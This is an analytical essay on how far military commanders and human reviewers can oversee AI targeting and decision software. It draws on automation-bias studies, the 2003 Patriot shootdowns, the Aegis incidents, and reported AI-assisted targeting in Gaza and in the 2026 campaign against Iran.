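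Pfaff imagines sensors that detect armoured vehicles in a valley, spread too widely for a defence and too irregularly for an attack. The staff suspect either a feint or a screen for something valuable, such as air defences. They search for radio signals and supply vehicles that would support one explanation or the other. Under Pfaff's method, they would also consider that nothing unusual may be happening, score how well each explanation accounts for the evidence, and weigh the best one against the risk the commander will accept. They would repeat the scoring in each round of decisions and watch for falling scores.

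Commanders can usefully ask two questions about any machine-written plan: what else could explain the evidence, and what would change our minds? The same software can suit one unit and not another, because a staff with experienced intelligence officers and an hour to spare can test a forecast that a tired, newly formed staff would accept.

Fit is much weaker as a measurement. Pfaff's measures are proposals, and several depend on scores from the same staff whose judgment is in question. One of his standards, "cognitive resonance", comes from the researchers Attila Putnoki and Tamás Orosz, who define it as how closely a system's recommendations match the decision-maker's evolving preferences and expectations. Software that told a general what she already believed could score very well on it. Pfaff also wants soldiers to question outputs and consider rival explanations, which should limit the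 danger, but a commander should still treat resonance as a warning sign at least as often as a reason for trust. Pfaff presents his framework as a complement to judging reliability, and for a detector the error rates should come first, because suiting the staff doesn't make a detector safer if only 16% of its alerts are right.

### The jet-engine objection

A sceptic may say that this asks too much, and that a battalion commander no more needs to understand a neural network than a pilot needs to understand the metallurgy of a turbine blade to fly safely.

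Commanders mostly do not need to know how an AI model computes its answers. They can ask every question in this section without that knowledge, because the questions concern how a system behaves. Pilots similarly learn the speeds and altitudes at which an aircraft can fly, what the gauges mean, and what to do when an engine fails. Pfaff agrees that commanders do not need a complete explanation. He writes that they already rely on tools they do not fully understand, because those tools are calibrated, bounded by procedures, and used within a profession that checks and challenges.

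An engine is a poor comparison for software that a staff uses to understand the battlefield. Pfaff objects that some AI systems change what commanders pay attention to and how they interpret it. An engine failure is usually obvious, but a detector can miss a launcher without anyone noticing. An enemy can also try to fool the detector, for example by repainting a truck, while he has no way to change how an engine burns fuel.

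Commanders need to know when an AI system's output needs correcting, as pilots do with an altimeter. An altimeter works out an aircraft's height from air pressure, and pilots must set it for the local pressure. A pilot who flies into an area of lower pressure without resetting it will be closer to the ground than the dial shows, even though the instrument is working properly. Pilots need to know about this error, though they don't need to know how to build an altimeter. A detector needs the same kind of correction when it is moved from a test range to a valley with few targets.

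The comparison with aviation also assumes that someone understands how the system works internally. Pilots can leave the turbine blades to the engineers and inspectors who have examined them. A commander can likewise leave the model's workings to specialists if such specialists exist, have examined the version she would be relying on, and can tell her what they found.

Nobody has settled how much a commander needs to know. Pfaff sees risks in both strict and lenient standards of responsibility. Commanders may avoid useful systems that they cannot fully understand if armies hold them responsible for everything they should have known. But if they are responsible only for what they could have known, people can use an opaque machine as an excuse for human failure.

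### What a battalion commander and a minister each need

A battalion commander and a defence minister both need to know a system's limits, but the useful questions differ.

| Subject | Battalion commander | Minister |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Does it work on this ground, in this weather, against this enemy? | Which conditions has nobody tested, and who allows units to use it there? |
| Errors | How many false alerts will today's search produce, and who will check them? | What rate of error have we accepted, who accepted it, and have we paid for enough analysts? |
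| Data | How old is this image, and what is missing from it? | Do units send back confirmed results, so that developers can correct the model? |
| Failure | How do we carry on without it? | Could the force still fight if the system failed everywhere at once? |
| Version | What has changed since we trained with it? | Who can change it, and who must approve the change? |

A minister should usually leave it to officers to interpret a confidence score for a particular warehouse. The minister's task is to decide how many missed targets to accept in exchange for a lower risk of striking the wrong people. Engineers can describe that trade-off, but they have no special authority to decide it. Written summaries may not prepare a minister for the decision. CSET's *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage* recommends involving senior decision-makers in developing,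 testing and evaluating the systems on which they will rely. A minister can't attend every trial, but would probably learn more from watching one important system fail than from another briefing on its success.

Battalions and the ministry also have to share information. The 2025 CSET report recommends that each unit have a "responsible AI officer", modelled on the safety officers many units already have. This officer would promote AI literacy, pass on new guidance and report incidents to a central repository that operators and researchers could search. The report also recommends that commanders recertify their units often, perhaps continuously, using records of how the system has performed.

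These proposals should be easier to adopt because they borrow from practices that armed forces already know. They would be weakest where a report embarrasses the unit that files it, and the authors expect that military leaders may be inclined to classify reports or keep them in official channels. Ministers will have to protect the people who report errors if they want accurate error rates.

### How officers and officials learn this

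President Trump's June 2026 memorandum gave the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until early October, to develop and implement a national-security AI curriculum. The curriculum must cover the limits of current AI and how to use the technology within official guidance. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced that it is ready. On December 7, Graham (2026) reported in *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel* that the department was still creating some "very basic" but required AI training. It is unclear whether this training is part of the curriculum Trump ordered.

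The Marine Corps' *Mandatory Completion of the Basic Artificial Intelligence Course* requires every active and reserve Marine, officer or enlisted, to finish an online course by December 31, 2026. The course takes 45 minutes and is meant to build awareness rather than technical expertise, according to Marine Corps Times' *Marines mandate servicewide AI training by year's end* (2026). Marines take it only once, though Semper Admin's *Basic AI Course (Mandatory)*, a guide for Marines, lists intermediate and advanced courses for the 2027 fiscal year. A course this short can introduce the vocabulary, but it cannot prepare a battalion commander to question the error rates of a particular targeting system, and its content will soon be out of date.

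Some training goes deeper, such as the two-day course described in *AI education enhances workforce productivity* (Smith, 2026). In February 2026, Army War College faculty taught Pennsylvania National Guard soldiers and civilians where AI can responsibly help with planning and staff work. Congress has concentrated on security. A provision of the yearly defence law gave the Pentagon until December 18, 2026, to add AI-related threats to its cybersecurity training, according to AGORA's summary, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515* (2025). That training may help staff recognise an attack on a model, but it won't teach them when to doubt a target nomination.

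The Pentagon also offers all its employees free lessons on GenAI.mil. The announcement from the Department of War, the Pentagon's new name for itself, describes them as "designed to build confidence in using AI". Although confidence is a reasonable aim for people who are afraid to try a useful tool, it is the wrong measure of success for someone who will supervise the tool. A course that raised confidence without showing failures could make automation bias worse.

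The Pentagon also has trouble identifying whom to train. GAO, the congressional auditor, urged it to define its AI workforce and set a timeline for doing so. The Pentagon planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026, but as of September 2025 it had given GAO no further information.

Hands-on trials come closer to giving commanders the knowledge they need. Allied forces used software called ConductorOS to combine sensor data in live-fire, amphibious and air operations during the 2025 exercise Talisman Sabre, according to Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline*. An exercise shows officers how a tool behaves with their own staff and radios, but they learn less about how it fails if the organisers mainly want it to succeed.

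Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, recommend that planners "break models in training" before using them in operations. Their advice follows a wargame at the Army War College in July 2025. One team had Donovan, a chat system from Scale AI running GPT-4o, and asked it for help as soon as the rules allowed. Its plan looked sound but didn't account for limits on resources. The team realised this half an hour into play, but one member still deferred to the software, saying "The machine said it was okay," and the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

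In another exercise that month, students planning a response to a Chinese cyberattack never considered Taiwan, and neither did the AI. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such systems cannot reason about unprecedented situations, but one omission by a model released in 2024, in a scenario that did not mention Taiwan, is far too little evidence, and current models are much stronger. The player's deference to a plan the team knew was flawed is more worrying, because a better model would not necessarily reduce such deference and might increase it.

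Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. It suggests why officers need training, but it does not compare trained officers with untrained ones, and neither can course completion records. A better test would give both groups the same mix of sound and flawed AI recommendations, then count how many flawed ones each group accepted and how many sound ones it rejected. Repeating the test six months later would show whether any benefit from training had lasted. The CSET paper calls for operators involved in lethal decisions to pass exams fitted to their role, and armed forces could include such a test in those exams.

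## Do human supervisors catch the machine's mistakes?

Officers can err by accepting a machine's flawed recommendation or by rejecting a sound one. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Algorithm aversion is their tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is more reliable than their own judgment. Training that reduces one tendency may increase the other, so a fair test of human supervision has to count both errors.

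The CSET study *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides automation bias into errors of commission, when people follow a machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they fail to act because the machine raised no alert. A supervisor makes the first kind of error by approving a farm trailer that the software has wrongly marked as a target with a yellow box, and the second by overlooking a launcher that the software didn't mark. An approval step can catch only the first kind, because the software never sends the unmarked launcher for approval.

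Automation bias can occur outside combat and without a deadline. The same study describes how Britain's Post Office relied on a faulty accounting system and wrongly prosecuted 736 of the people who ran its branches. The people who used the system's figures had plenty of contrary evidence, but they found it more believable that hundreds of branch operators were stealing than that the software was faulty.

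### When review helps

Suppose that software is wrong at a rate *e*. Human reviewers catch a share *c* of its errors, but they also wrongly overrule a share *w* of its correct outputs. The error rate after review is:

final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

If 100 of 1,000 target nominations are wrong, reviewers who catch 30% of the errors will reject 30 and let 70 through. If they also overrule 5% of the 900 sound nominations, they will reject 45 real targets. That makes 115 wrong decisions, compared with 100 if they had approved everything, so review would raise the error rate from 10% to 11.5%.

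Review lowers the total error rate only if reviewers correct more errors than they introduce. This requires *ec* to be greater than *(1 − e)w*, where *e* is the software's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that reviewers catch, and *w* is the share of sound outputs they overrule. If the software is wrong 10% of the time and reviewers overrule 5% of sound outputs, they must catch more than 45% of the errors for review to help. This becomes harder as the software improves. If the software were wrong only 1% of the time, reviewers with the same habits would raise the error rate to almost 6%.

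The total is a poor guide when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. In the example, review prevents 30 strikes on the wrong target but loses 45 real targets. Review still does more good than harm if striking a wrong target is more than one and a half times as bad as losing a real one, as it would be for the major reviewing a warehouse that may have people inside.

Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of errors as software improves, because people who almost never see a machine fail have little reason to keep looking for failures. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

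### Two shootdowns in Iraq

Early on March 23, 2003, a few days into the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. A symbol on its radar display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, was heading straight for the crew. They fired in self-defence, but the object was a British Tornado jet descending towards its base, and both airmen died.

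The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry. Patriot's computer classified objects by their flight path and other features, including whether they answered an electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered models from around the world, not just the threat known to be in Iraq, and the Tornado's descent met them. The jet also failed to answer the IFF signal, most likely because of a power failure that its cockpit did not display.

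The crew had little information they could use to challenge the computer. Patriot displays the computer's conclusions as icons, according to MIT Technology Review, so the crew saw a missile symbol rather than an unidentified object. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have helped them recognise a friendly jet. The battery also had not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.

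The RAF inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. An Army researcher later put the time at less than ten seconds, but the inquiry had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, so its figure is probably more accurate. The inquiry also found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the jet's flight path was changing. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Their training covered generic threats but neglected Iraq's weapons and false alarms. The Pentagon reported in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) that the American investigation had concluded the crew followed their procedures and rules of engagement.

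On April 2, a Patriot brought down an American F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time more people were involved in the decision. Two batteries each reported an incoming Iraqi missile to a command centre, which ordered the battery that appeared to be under threat to prepare to launch (NBC News, *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*). The military took more than 20 months to release a public summary of the investigation, and the summary did not explain why both batteries were wrong. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the operators responsible (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*).

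Patriot also did what the Army had sent it to do. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. At least eight engagements succeeded, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. The board called this a substantial success. A largely automatic procedure makes sense against a heavy missile attack because a delay can be fatal.

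Iraq's missile attacks were light, however, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile that Patriot engaged. With so few real targets among so many friendly aircraft, even a very low rate of misclassification could cause a tragedy. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, and noted that this would require new software, displays and training.

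The Army knew before the war that Patriot misclassified aircraft. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) used the official inquiries to study how the Army had fitted the system to its crews. Tests had repeatedly shown the fault, but developers did not fully fix it and trainers did not teach crews about it. Two of the 11 American engagements were against friendly aircraft. The Army's own inquiry criticised training that consisted of "rote drills" and called Patriot "too lethal" for crews prepared to such a limited standard. Hawley warned against blaming the operators too much, because they had largely done what the Army taught them.

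*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field. Patriot's history supports this only in part. The broad classification criteria and the misleading symbol were in place before the crew began its shift, but the Army could have loaded the missing codes and taught crews about false alarms at any time. Changing habits was harder. Hawley found that the conditions that had led to the shootdowns were still "all-too-frequent" in a 2006 test of new Patriot software.

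### Patriot and Aegis

The US Navy's Aegis system does a similar job from ships. Like Patriot, it can identify a threat and fire at it without further human action, or its crew can carry out those steps. Kahn and colleagues (2024) use the two systems to show that organisations can treat similar machines very differently.

| | Patriot in 2003 | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred way of working | Automatic engagement was the default | People make the key decisions, even when automatic functions are on |
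| Who identifies a target | A small crew in a van | Several qualified officers and sailors |
| What training stressed | Speed and trust in the system | The crew's responsibility, and the chance that equipment is faulty |
| Best-known failure | Crews trusted a wrong classification | A crew misread or ignored correct information |

The Aegis failure happened in 1988, when the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. According to the study, Aegis correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending. The crew were fighting Iranian boats at the time, had received warnings of an attack, and knew that an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship the year before. They might not have shot down the airliner if they had trusted Aegis more.

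A crew that distrusts its equipment is not necessarily more cautious about firing. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that IFF equipment might well be malfunctioning, which is a good reason to doubt that a silent aircraft is hostile. Yet it also told crews that they must assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and no correct reply came, a rule that would not have protected the Tornado.

The comparison cannot show which service's approach is safer. The study gives no error rate for either system, and ships at sea do not face the same air traffic as a battery beside a busy air base. In December 2024, a month after the study appeared, the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* mistakenly shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both aviators survived.

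Patriot shows that requiring a person's approval may add little. In some of the 2003 incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode, and a person "in the loop" confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified aircraft. One researcher quoted in the study concluded that a semi-automatic system with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automatic.

### What experiments have measured

Experiments can show how people respond to many pieces of good and bad advice, whereas accident inquiries usually examine a single disaster. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, they judged ten pictures, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received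 a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether its source had completed extensive testing or was still being tested.

People with a moderate background in AI, a measure that combined knowledge, familiarity and experience, were the most likely to change their answers after AI advice. They switched 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for people with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among beginners, who know enough to be impressed by AI but too little to recognise its limits. Switching also varied with skill at the task. Participants who got every practice picture right switched 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got them all wrong.

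Switching is an imperfect measure of automation bias because people were right to follow some of the advice. Many participants also needed help, since they averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, little better than chance. A trained analyst with good reason to trust their own judgment might behave quite differently.

Kahn and colleagues therefore gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier sample who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and the comparison group in 9.0%. Counting only trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for practice scores and other differences,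 the researchers estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the comparison group 18.2%.

The study also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and concludes that aversion was much more common than automation bias. That conclusion is doubtful because the study seems to have included trials in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 524 trials with AI advice, and the study counts 516, nearly all of them. If so, a cadet who had the right answer, saw that the AI agreed and changed nothing would count as having rejected its advice. A fair measure of aversion would include only people who began with the wrong answer.

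The finding on automation bias is sounder, but its cause is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may protect cadets from this bias. But a participant's AI background did not significantly predict errors once the researchers accounted for other differences. Cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice pictures right, compared with 52% for the public. The researchers adjusted for this, but five pictures give only a rough measure of skill. Finally, the public took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT had made AI familiar to most people.

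Officers' opinions of AI may not predict how they use it. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) describes an October 2023 survey of officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, many of whom had combat experience. Each officer read either a scenario in which AI made tactical or strategic decisions under human or machine oversight, or a baseline scenario that specified neither the type of decision nor the type of oversight. Compared with the baseline, trust was 18.8% lower when AI made strategic decisions under machine oversight and 10.5% lower when it made them under human oversight.

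Officers supported tactical AI under machine oversight significantly more than they trusted it. Lushenko suggests that they may feel obliged to accept such weapons, which they expect to be decisive against a strong enemy. He surveyed a convenience sample, the officers he could reach, so the percentages may not hold for the wider force. The gap is still a useful warning to a minister, because officers who say they distrust a system may use it anyway.

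None of these studies reproduces the job of a targeting analyst. A wrong answer could not kill anyone, and nobody was 19 hours into a shift. The advice was apparently wrong about half the time, far more often than an army would tolerate from a real system. Participants also gave their own answer before seeing the machine's, while an analyst using Maven sees the yellow box first and may never form an independent view. Because the researchers offered a correction only after giving advice, they could not measure errors of omission.

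The shootdowns involved real crews under real pressure, but inquiries into them describe the false alarms that crews believed and leave out those that crews correctly ignored. Neither body of evidence gives a commander the values of *c* and *w* needed to work out whether review improves a particular system.

### Which remedies work?

Explanations are a popular remedy because a reviewer who knows why software flagged a warehouse should be better able to spot a mistake. Kahn and colleagues' West Point study cites a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti in support of a more selective approach. The review found that the most effective designs got people to engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. The explanation "Covered lorries arrived on two consecutive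 nights" is useful to the major if she can open the images and count the lorries; otherwise, it mainly makes the recommendation sound more convincing.

Telling users how far to trust a system has worked for some people. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the source of the advice had completed extensive testing and in 4.6% when testing was still under way. The matched members of the public changed theirs at almost the same rate in both conditions, 11.7% and 11.4%. This suggests that a warning label helps people who understand why testing matters. But the labels contained no error rates, so the result does not show how officers would respond to a score of 0.94 rather than 0.70.

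Too many warnings can cause people to miss an important one. Kahn and colleagues' 2024 study describes the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice led to inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot switched off. The crew then stalled the aircraft. The computer announced the stall, but the crew did not recognise it because so many other alerts were distracting them. For the major, one clear notice that the newest image is two hours old is probably more useful than a screen full of caveats.

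Practice with known errors would most directly address the gap in the Patriot crews' training. The Defense Science Board wanted them to train on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises", according to an extract that Hawley quotes. Such exercises would also give a commander estimates of *c* and *w* for her own reviewers. But if half the recommendations in an exercise are wrong, trainees may learn to overrule far too often in real operations, where perhaps one in twenty is wrong. Exercises should also include long runs of correct output, because attention lapses during them.

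Crews can take a course without learning from it. Before the 2006 Patriot test, Hawley watched a unit complete its scheduled training events but miss its performance goals.

The effect of adding a second reviewer depends on who can overrule the software. Suppose that each reviewer catches 30% of errors and wrongly overrules 5% of sound outputs, as before, and that the two make their mistakes independently.

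| Arrangement, for 1,000 nominations | Wrong targets approved | Real targets rejected | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| One reviewer | 70 | 45 | 115 |
| Two reviewers, either can reject | 49 | 88 | 137 |
| Two reviewers, both must agree to reject | 91 | 2 | 93 |

Two reviewers who can each veto a target approve 30% fewer wrong targets than a single reviewer, but they also reject almost twice as many real ones. That trade-off may suit strikes in a town. Requiring both reviewers to agree before rejecting a target produces the fewest errors overall, but it lets through nine in ten of the wrong targets.

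The calculation also assumes that the two reviewers judge independently, which is hard when both look at the same screen. The command centre in the F/A-18 case had reports from two batteries, but both came from Patriot crews and both were wrong. A second reviewer adds more if she has a different source of information or records her own judgment before she sees the software's answer. After the shootdowns, the Army tested a larger command post for Patriot battalions, modelled on the combat centres of Aegis ships. Hawley thought it might give crews a better picture of the airspace, but said the Army still had to show that it could do so in time.

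### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer needs enough skill to notice that a machine is wrong, and relying on the machine can weaken that skill. The 2024 CSET study describes how the Air France crash raised this concern. Automation had made flying much safer, but it had also given pilots fewer chances to handle an aircraft in difficult conditions. When the autopilot disconnected, the pilots had to take over in a situation they had little recent practice handling.

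Patriot officers had a similar problem, according to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). They had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of friendly and enemy aircraft had "atrophied". The Army attributed this to the focus of their training, not to automation alone. This is a reason for some optimism, because an army can change its training without giving up the machine.

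In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who both teach at the US Army's staff college, fear that commanders could lose moral judgment as well as technical skill. They draw on Aristotle's idea that people acquire practical wisdom by repeatedly making decisions and reflecting on them. A commander who routinely defers to software gets less of that practice, even if the software's recommendations are excellent. Ringquist and Thompson do not want commanders to reject AI, and say that someone who habitually ignores a useful tool lacks prudence.

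Their argument is plausible but philosophical, with no measurements of commanders before and after adopting AI. Software could also improve judgment if it took over clerical work and left a commander more time to consider who might be inside the warehouse. Whether it does depends partly on her superiors, who could use up the time saved by giving her more targets to approve.

Losing a skill matters more for a targeting analyst than for someone who uses a reliable calculator instead of doing long division, because the army is counting on the analyst to recognise when the software is wrong. Regular practice without the software would help her keep that ability, but it would also slow her work, and the army bought the software for speed. Units could limit the delay by having analysts judge a small random sample of images before they see the machine's labels. This would keep the analysts in practice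 and, once someone had established what each image showed, let units check whether the analysts' accuracy was slipping.

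## What happened to oversight when AI helped choose targets in Gaza and Iran?

The experiments on automation bias used volunteers and practice pictures. Israel's war in Gaza and the American campaign against Iran in 2026 come closer to a field test, because officers in both wars had to judge thousands of real targets that software had helped to find. The evidence from these wars is much messier, though, because both armed forces keep their targeting records secret. The public account rests largely on claims by unnamed officers and officials and on denials, and outsiders cannot check either.

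### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described two targeting systems in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. His main sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommended buildings to attack. Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The officers said that early in the war Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

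According to these officers, the army approved wide use of Lavender's list about two weeks into the war, after intelligence staff checked several hundred names by hand and found about 90% of them correct. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The officers also said the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians when the target was one junior militant, and more than 100 for some senior commanders.

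The Israeli military rejects this account. The Cove reports that the military acknowledged that Lavender exists but called it a database for cross-referencing intelligence. The military said that its systems help human analysts without replacing them, and dismissed the +972 figures as baseless. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful.

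Both accounts could be true, because the military was describing its rules and the officers were describing what they and their colleagues did. An army can require an independent examination and still have reviewers who spend 20 seconds on it. Only the approval records could show how often reviews were that short.

Later reporting supports the officers' account of how much civilian harm was permitted. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on October 7, 2023, the day of the Hamas attack, let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that risked killing up to 20 civilians. The military told the newspaper that it had changed its rules after the attack but had continued to follow the law. The length of the reviews and Lavender's error rate are still disputed.

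If the reported sample was typical, a list of 37,000 names would include about 3,700 people who were not militants. Confirming that each target was a man would catch very few of them. The officers said Lavender's mistakes included men who shared a militant's name or had acquired a militant's old phone, and these men would pass the check. A skilled, well-rested reviewer would do no better than a tired one, because the check did not test whether the person was a militant.

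A shortage of staff also does not fully explain why the check was so short. At 20 seconds a name, one person could review the whole list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At ten minutes a name, the review would take about 6,200 hours, which 31 analysts could complete in the same five weeks. Good evidence may have been scarcer than analysts, and some targets would have moved while the staff looked for it. But a large army could have assigned enough people to check each name for longer, so if the officers' account is right, somebody decided that 20 seconds was enough.

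The Cove argues that an army using such recommendations on a large scale needs a settled procedure for approving them, whether reviews took 20 seconds or 200 and whether the error rate was 10% or 1%. That is right, but the disputed numbers still matter. An error rate of 10% would mean 3,700 wrongly marked people, compared with 370 at 1%, and a settled procedure could still allow only 20 seconds for each review.

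The same article cites Peter Layton, who warned in a 2025 piece for the British defence institute RUSI that targeting software favours what it can count and targets that are easy to attack. This is consistent with the +972 account, whose sources said the army often bombed suspected junior militants in their homes, where it could find them most easily and where their families were likely to be.

### How American forces used Maven against Iran

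Operation Epic Fury, the American air and missile campaign against Iran, began on February 28, 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them.

In *Written Statement for the Record*, given to a House subcommittee in May, Pentagon AI chief Cameron Stanley (2026) credited Maven and a companion data platform with enabling American forces to strike "upwards of 13,000 targets" within weeks. He said that more than 50,000 people used Maven and that it gave everyone from front-line operators to the president a shared view of the war.

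Stanley said that the software had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds" and the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East from weeks to hours. He defined neither measure. Presumably the seconds refer to a single step, such as matching a weapon to a target, and the hours to coordinating many units, so applying the first figure to the whole process would greatly overestimate its speed. Stanley gave no error rate or estimate of civilian deaths, and he did not say who approved the strikes.

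*Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) puts the number of targets in the first 24 hours at more than 1,000, ten times what had been possible before Maven. That is an average of one every 86 seconds, although many teams were working at once.

News reports disagree about what the figure of 1,000 counts. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes 1,000 attacks that Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, reportedly helped orchestrate. The Decoder describes about 1,000 targets that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested. The difference matters because officers can reject a suggested target. If they struck 1,000 of 1,050 suggested targets, they probably accepted most of what they saw, while 1,000 of 5,000 would suggest that they filtered much more heavily. The Pentagon could reveal a good deal about its supervision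 by publishing how many suggestions officers rejected.

Claude's exact role is also uncertain. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. A person familiar with the Pentagon's use of Claude told The Independent that it helps staff get through large volumes of intelligence reports, and that people decide what to strike. On this account, Claude was used before the decision but could still influence it, since an officer who reads a summary may never see a warning it omitted. American forces were using Claude even though the government had moved to end its work with Anthropic the day before the war.

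Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, has said that humans make the final decisions to strike, as a Council on Foreign Relations panel noted. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for the lawful use of AI. These statements give the official position on who decides, but not the rank of the people who approved strikes, how much time they had or what evidence they saw.

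An earlier NOTUS article, *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*, found that leaders of the House's defence committees did not know how the military was using AI against Iran. Representative Rob Wittman, a Republican on the Armed Services Committee, was nevertheless confident that a person was in the loop for every strike. He may well have been right, but Patriot crews were also in the loop in 2003 when their batteries shot down friendly aircraft.

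### The case for faster targeting

Joseph Votel, a retired general who led American forces in the Middle East, told Task & Purpose that he favours using AI to help select targets because it can search large amounts of data much faster than people. David Deptula, who planned the main air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, told the same outlet that AI may support the chain of decisions leading to a strike, but that the important question is whether it controls those decisions. By that standard, Maven's official role in Iran was acceptable.

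The most detailed favourable evidence predates the war. Emelia Probasco's CSET study, *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), examines how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps adopted Maven through a series of exercises. The corps's targeting cell of about 20 people matched a far larger one from the Iraq war. Probasco gave much of the credit to the way engineers worked beside soldiers and kept changing the software in response to what they learned. Stanley gave Congress a similar account of engineers and analysts in Maven's early years.

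The study is better evidence about staffing than about mistakes, because an exercise has no unknown civilians in it. The corps hoped to make 1,000 good targeting decisions an hour. If 20 people shared them equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. That is plenty of time to dismiss a picture of an empty road, but it would be enough to approve an attack on a building only if somebody had already checked the target carefully.

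Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its rate fell below 30%. Even a mediocre detector can help narrow a search. Current models are probably much better, but the armed forces should have current figures, and Stanley did not give Congress any.

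Speed is most valuable against targets that move, such as missile launchers. Iran did fire back with drones and missiles, including at commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, according to Stanley. But the campaign's best-known mistake involved a building that had stood for years.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, an attack destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including more than 120 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. The school stood at the edge of a compound belonging to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

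At first neither attacker accepted responsibility. An Israeli military spokesperson told Human Rights Watch (2026) that Israel was not aware of any Israeli strikes in the area. The research group Bellingcat then authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school. ProPublica noted that the United States was the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. An unnamed American official told NPR that by March 11 a preliminary Pentagon assessment had found the United States at fault (*Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, 2026).

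The missile probably hit its intended target. Amnesty concluded that guided weapons had directly hit the school and 12 other structures in the compound. This suggests that American planners had put the school building on their target list, so the important question is how the building got there.

The school had once been part of the military site. A Washington Post analysis of old satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that the school gained separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016. An outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. Anyone who had compared the target record with a recent image would have had good reason to stop.

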